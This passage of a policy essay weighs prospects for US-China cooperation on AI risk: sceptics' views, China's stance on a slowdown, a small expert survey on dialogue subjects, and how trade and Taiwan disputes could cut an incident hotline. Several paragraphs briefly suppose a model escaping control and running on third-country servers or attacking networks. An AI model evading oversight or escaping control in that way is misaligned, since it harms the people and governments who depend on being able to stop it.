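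Other sceptics expect little even from talks. The Washington Examiner's *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, an opinion article, calls direct cooperation with China on catastrophic risks "an illusion", though it does not rule out trying. Kimmel describes a group of American hawks who think Beijing gains by dragging out negotiations and doubt that the two sides mean the same thing by their words. When Xi asks for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting Chinese technology from foreigners. American terms are similarly ambiguous. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* observes that "safety" implies a shared vulnerability, while "security", the word Washington now prefers, implies an advantage to maximise.

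Kimmel answers that the two governments already discuss export controls in economic talks and should keep them there, and that they will never agree about censorship. He thinks a range of risks threatens both countries apart from these two issues, and that the hawks have not shown why talks about those risks would fail.

### Would China really refuse to slow down?

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears Americans argue that the United States must slow down before it builds something that escapes control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. He finds that people who make this argument often add that they are not experts on China.

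Evidence suggests that China has not decided whether it would slow AI development. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang 2026) reports that Beijing did not officially respond to American calls for slower development in June and July. The attacks came in September, after Amodei had combined the idea with tighter chip controls on China, and they were mostly about how he had described China. Many Chinese technologists and policy experts doubt his motives or think a slowdown is impractical. Some influential members of China's AI policy community have shown interest in private conversations, though Zhuang stresses that the wider community is not embracing the idea. These conversations cannot show what Xi would accept.

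Chinese advocates of cooperation mostly ask for a more limited form of it. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" and names loss of control among the problems neither can solve alone. Cui Tiankai, who as ambassador spoke of bending the Ebola curve together, told a security conference in Beijing in September 2026 that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI.

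Xiao makes the most practical case. She accepts that distrust will continue. She criticises Washington for asking to discuss shared dangers while treating Chinese AI as a threat, and Beijing for calling for serious technical talks without publishing an agenda. She would start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, where she sees the clearest opportunity, and add a technical working group on testing and incident reports. In her view the obstacles are more political than technical, because unofficial experts already discuss many of these subjects. The pandemic supports that view but not her hopes for official cooperation, since American and Chinese scientists kept publishing together in 2020 while their governments fell out.

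### What thirteen experts thought feasible

Before the September summit, Kimmel surveyed seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work. Each person rated 12 possible subjects for an official AI dialogue on a scale of 1 to 5, once for the chance of meaningful progress and once for how much progress would reduce serious risks.

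Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials rated feasibility above 50% for only two subjects, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every subject and also considered the subjects more urgent.

When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four subjects ranked highest: the danger of AI helping someone make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Loss of control, the danger that advocates of the shared-threat claim stress most, was not among them.

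The survey is too small to be strong evidence. In a group of seven, changing one person's rating by one point moves the average by a seventh of a point. Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and their referrals, and the group with government experience was entirely American, so its ratings don't show what Beijing would consider feasible. The gap between the groups is still informative. It may mean that the officials learned from failed negotiations, or that past disappointments have made them too pessimistic about a new subject. People who take part in Track II talks are also likely to believe in them.

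### Could a quarrel cut the AI channel?

Beijing suspended climate talks in 2022 over Taiwan, and it could use an AI dialogue as leverage in the same way if Washington seemed to want the dialogue more than Beijing did. Linkage to other disputes was already a problem at the first AI talks in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. The natural bargain would be "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease those controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

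Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, would reject such an offer. He argues that safety work takes sustained effort, and that a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. The climate record gives another reason for caution, because a government that has been given something in return for its cooperation can threaten to withdraw it. But refusing to bargain does not stop safety talks from becoming tied to other disputes. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks, and Washington restricted chips again three days before the Shenzhen summit.

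The incident line seems especially exposed to trade disputes. Yang reports that, for now, it is an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier, who also negotiate with each other over trade. They have their presidents' attention and already know each other, which could save time in an emergency. But a dispute over tariffs could damage the only line the two countries have for dealing with a runaway model. Xiao suggests emergency contact points between the responsible agencies, which would give them a second route.

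Beijing would risk more by closing this line than it did by suspending climate talks. Its solar farms kept cutting emissions without the talks, but it would need information from Washington within hours if an American model were attacking Chinese networks. But the history of military hotlines is discouraging. War on the Rocks recounts that the two countries announced a secure line between their presidents in 1998 and agreed on a defence line in 2008. During the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, Kimmel writes, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on the defence line, but the Chinese military did not connect him, even though both sides had an interest in avoiding a clash.

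### A danger elsewhere and a limit at home

In 2014 Americans and Chinese could work together against Ebola in Sierra Leone without opening their own laboratories to each other or giving up an advantage. The nearest equivalent in AI is misuse by terrorists and criminals. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that such groups could use AI to attack both countries by crippling infrastructure or creating new biological weapons. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* says an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University began in 2019 helped produce a common understanding of the AI risks from non-state actors.

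Terrorist use of AI only partly resembles Ebola, because terrorists would probably use a model built by an American or Chinese company. Some of the work, such as repairing open-source software or warning each other about attacks, would require little sacrifice from either country. The former officials' relative optimism about software repair fits the Ebola record. But keeping dangerous models away from terrorists also requires each country to restrain its own companies by limiting what they may release.

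Loss of control gives the two countries even less to do together abroad. If an escaped system were running on servers in a third country, American and Chinese engineers might help shut it down together. But preventing the escape would depend on how each government supervised its own laboratories and whether it let them keep building stronger models. Acting together against a danger in a third country looks easier than this, but it is still not easy, since the two countries reported no joint work against Ebola in Congo in 2018 or 2026.

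Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own systems safer for its own security and share some of what it learned, without joint work or binding limits. He would be willing to share a technique that made a rival's model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. The Center for American Progress likewise thinks the United States might benefit from publishing some research on controlling AI even if China published nothing, because safer Chinese models would endanger Americans less.

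Parallel action on climate survived the dispute over Taiwan because China could sell solar panels and wanted cleaner air. AI companies have similar reasons to prevent embarrassing failures, but they also earn more by releasing stronger models sooner. Parallel action is therefore least likely to produce safety measures that cause long delays. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough and that the two governments would then have to adapt quickly, though even the 2014 climate targets took them nine months.
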